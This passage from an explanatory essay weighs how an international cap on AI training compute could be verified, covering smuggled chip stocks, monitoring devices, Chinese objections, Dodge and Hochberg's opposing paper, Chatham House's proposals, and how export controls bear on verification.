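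Existing stocks would be a problem from the first day of an agreement. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, and their owners have good reason not to declare them. New production will soon make this a much smaller share, but 660,000 H100s would still be more than twice the number needed to reach the highest training cap. The hidden stock would become less dangerous only as the chips failed. An amnesty for owners who declared their chips might bring in more of them than a threat of punishment.

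Chips also have too many ordinary uses for governments to limit their number as they limited battleships. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity for this reason. Most proposals therefore cap training and leave existing models in general use. Training is becoming harder to distinguish from use, because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding its successes. To an outside observer, this can look a lot like answering customers' questions.

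### Would China accept it?

TSMC, ASML, Nvidia and the main memory makers are all in the United States or countries that depend on it for their security. China might reasonably fear that Washington would use a registry to spy on Chinese data centers, or cut off supplies during an unrelated dispute. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors.

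Baker and colleagues suggest external monitoring devices that both sides have examined and that work with either side's chips. China would then not have to trust Nvidia, and the United States would not have to trust Huawei. But American companies would have to let Chinese-approved devices into their data centers, and Congress might find that as hard to accept as China would find Nvidia's tracking software. A treaty could also promise China a fixed supply of chips and require notice of sales to other countries, much as the Washington treaty required notice of warship orders.

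Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject the whole idea. They argue that chip time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped, and that China would cheat while American companies obeyed the law. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, tools and cloud access instead. (They say that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing the argument against counting.)

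Dodge and Hochberg are right about trained models, which are files that anyone can copy. Chip time is different, because an inspector who knows how many chips a site holds also knows the most work it can do in a month. Their own policy requires governments to track chips, since governments cannot keep chips from China without knowing where they are. But a treaty needs more accurate tracking than export controls do. Chips that leak through export controls only make the controls somewhat less effective, while the same number hidden from a treaty could put the side that complied at a serious disadvantage.

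Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, but recommends adding controls. It suggests combining limits on training with identity checks on cloud customers and restrictions on who can use advanced models. These measures would make evasion harder for a company that rents its computing power, but would do little to restrain a government with its own chips and models. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore still need inspections.

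### Does denial now make agreement harder later?

Denying China EUV machines probably makes a future limit easier to check. As long as the most advanced chips come from a few plants outside China, inspectors can count most of the world's computing power at those plants. Washington could also offer to ease the controls in return for a limit. Companies are already developing tracking methods for export enforcement, which a treaty could use.

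The controls on chips may have the opposite effect. They give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips they own and to buy from Huawei, whose output no foreign government can count. The Townhall column compares this to 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. The columnist voted for that law and now regrets the result. The controls have almost certainly made it harder to get an honest inventory of China's chips, whatever their effect on Huawei's growth.

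A limit on AI would be easiest to verify before China can make advanced chips entirely by itself, which people close to its EUV program did not expect before 2030. But that is also when China has the most to fear from a treaty that leaves America's allies in control of its chip supply.
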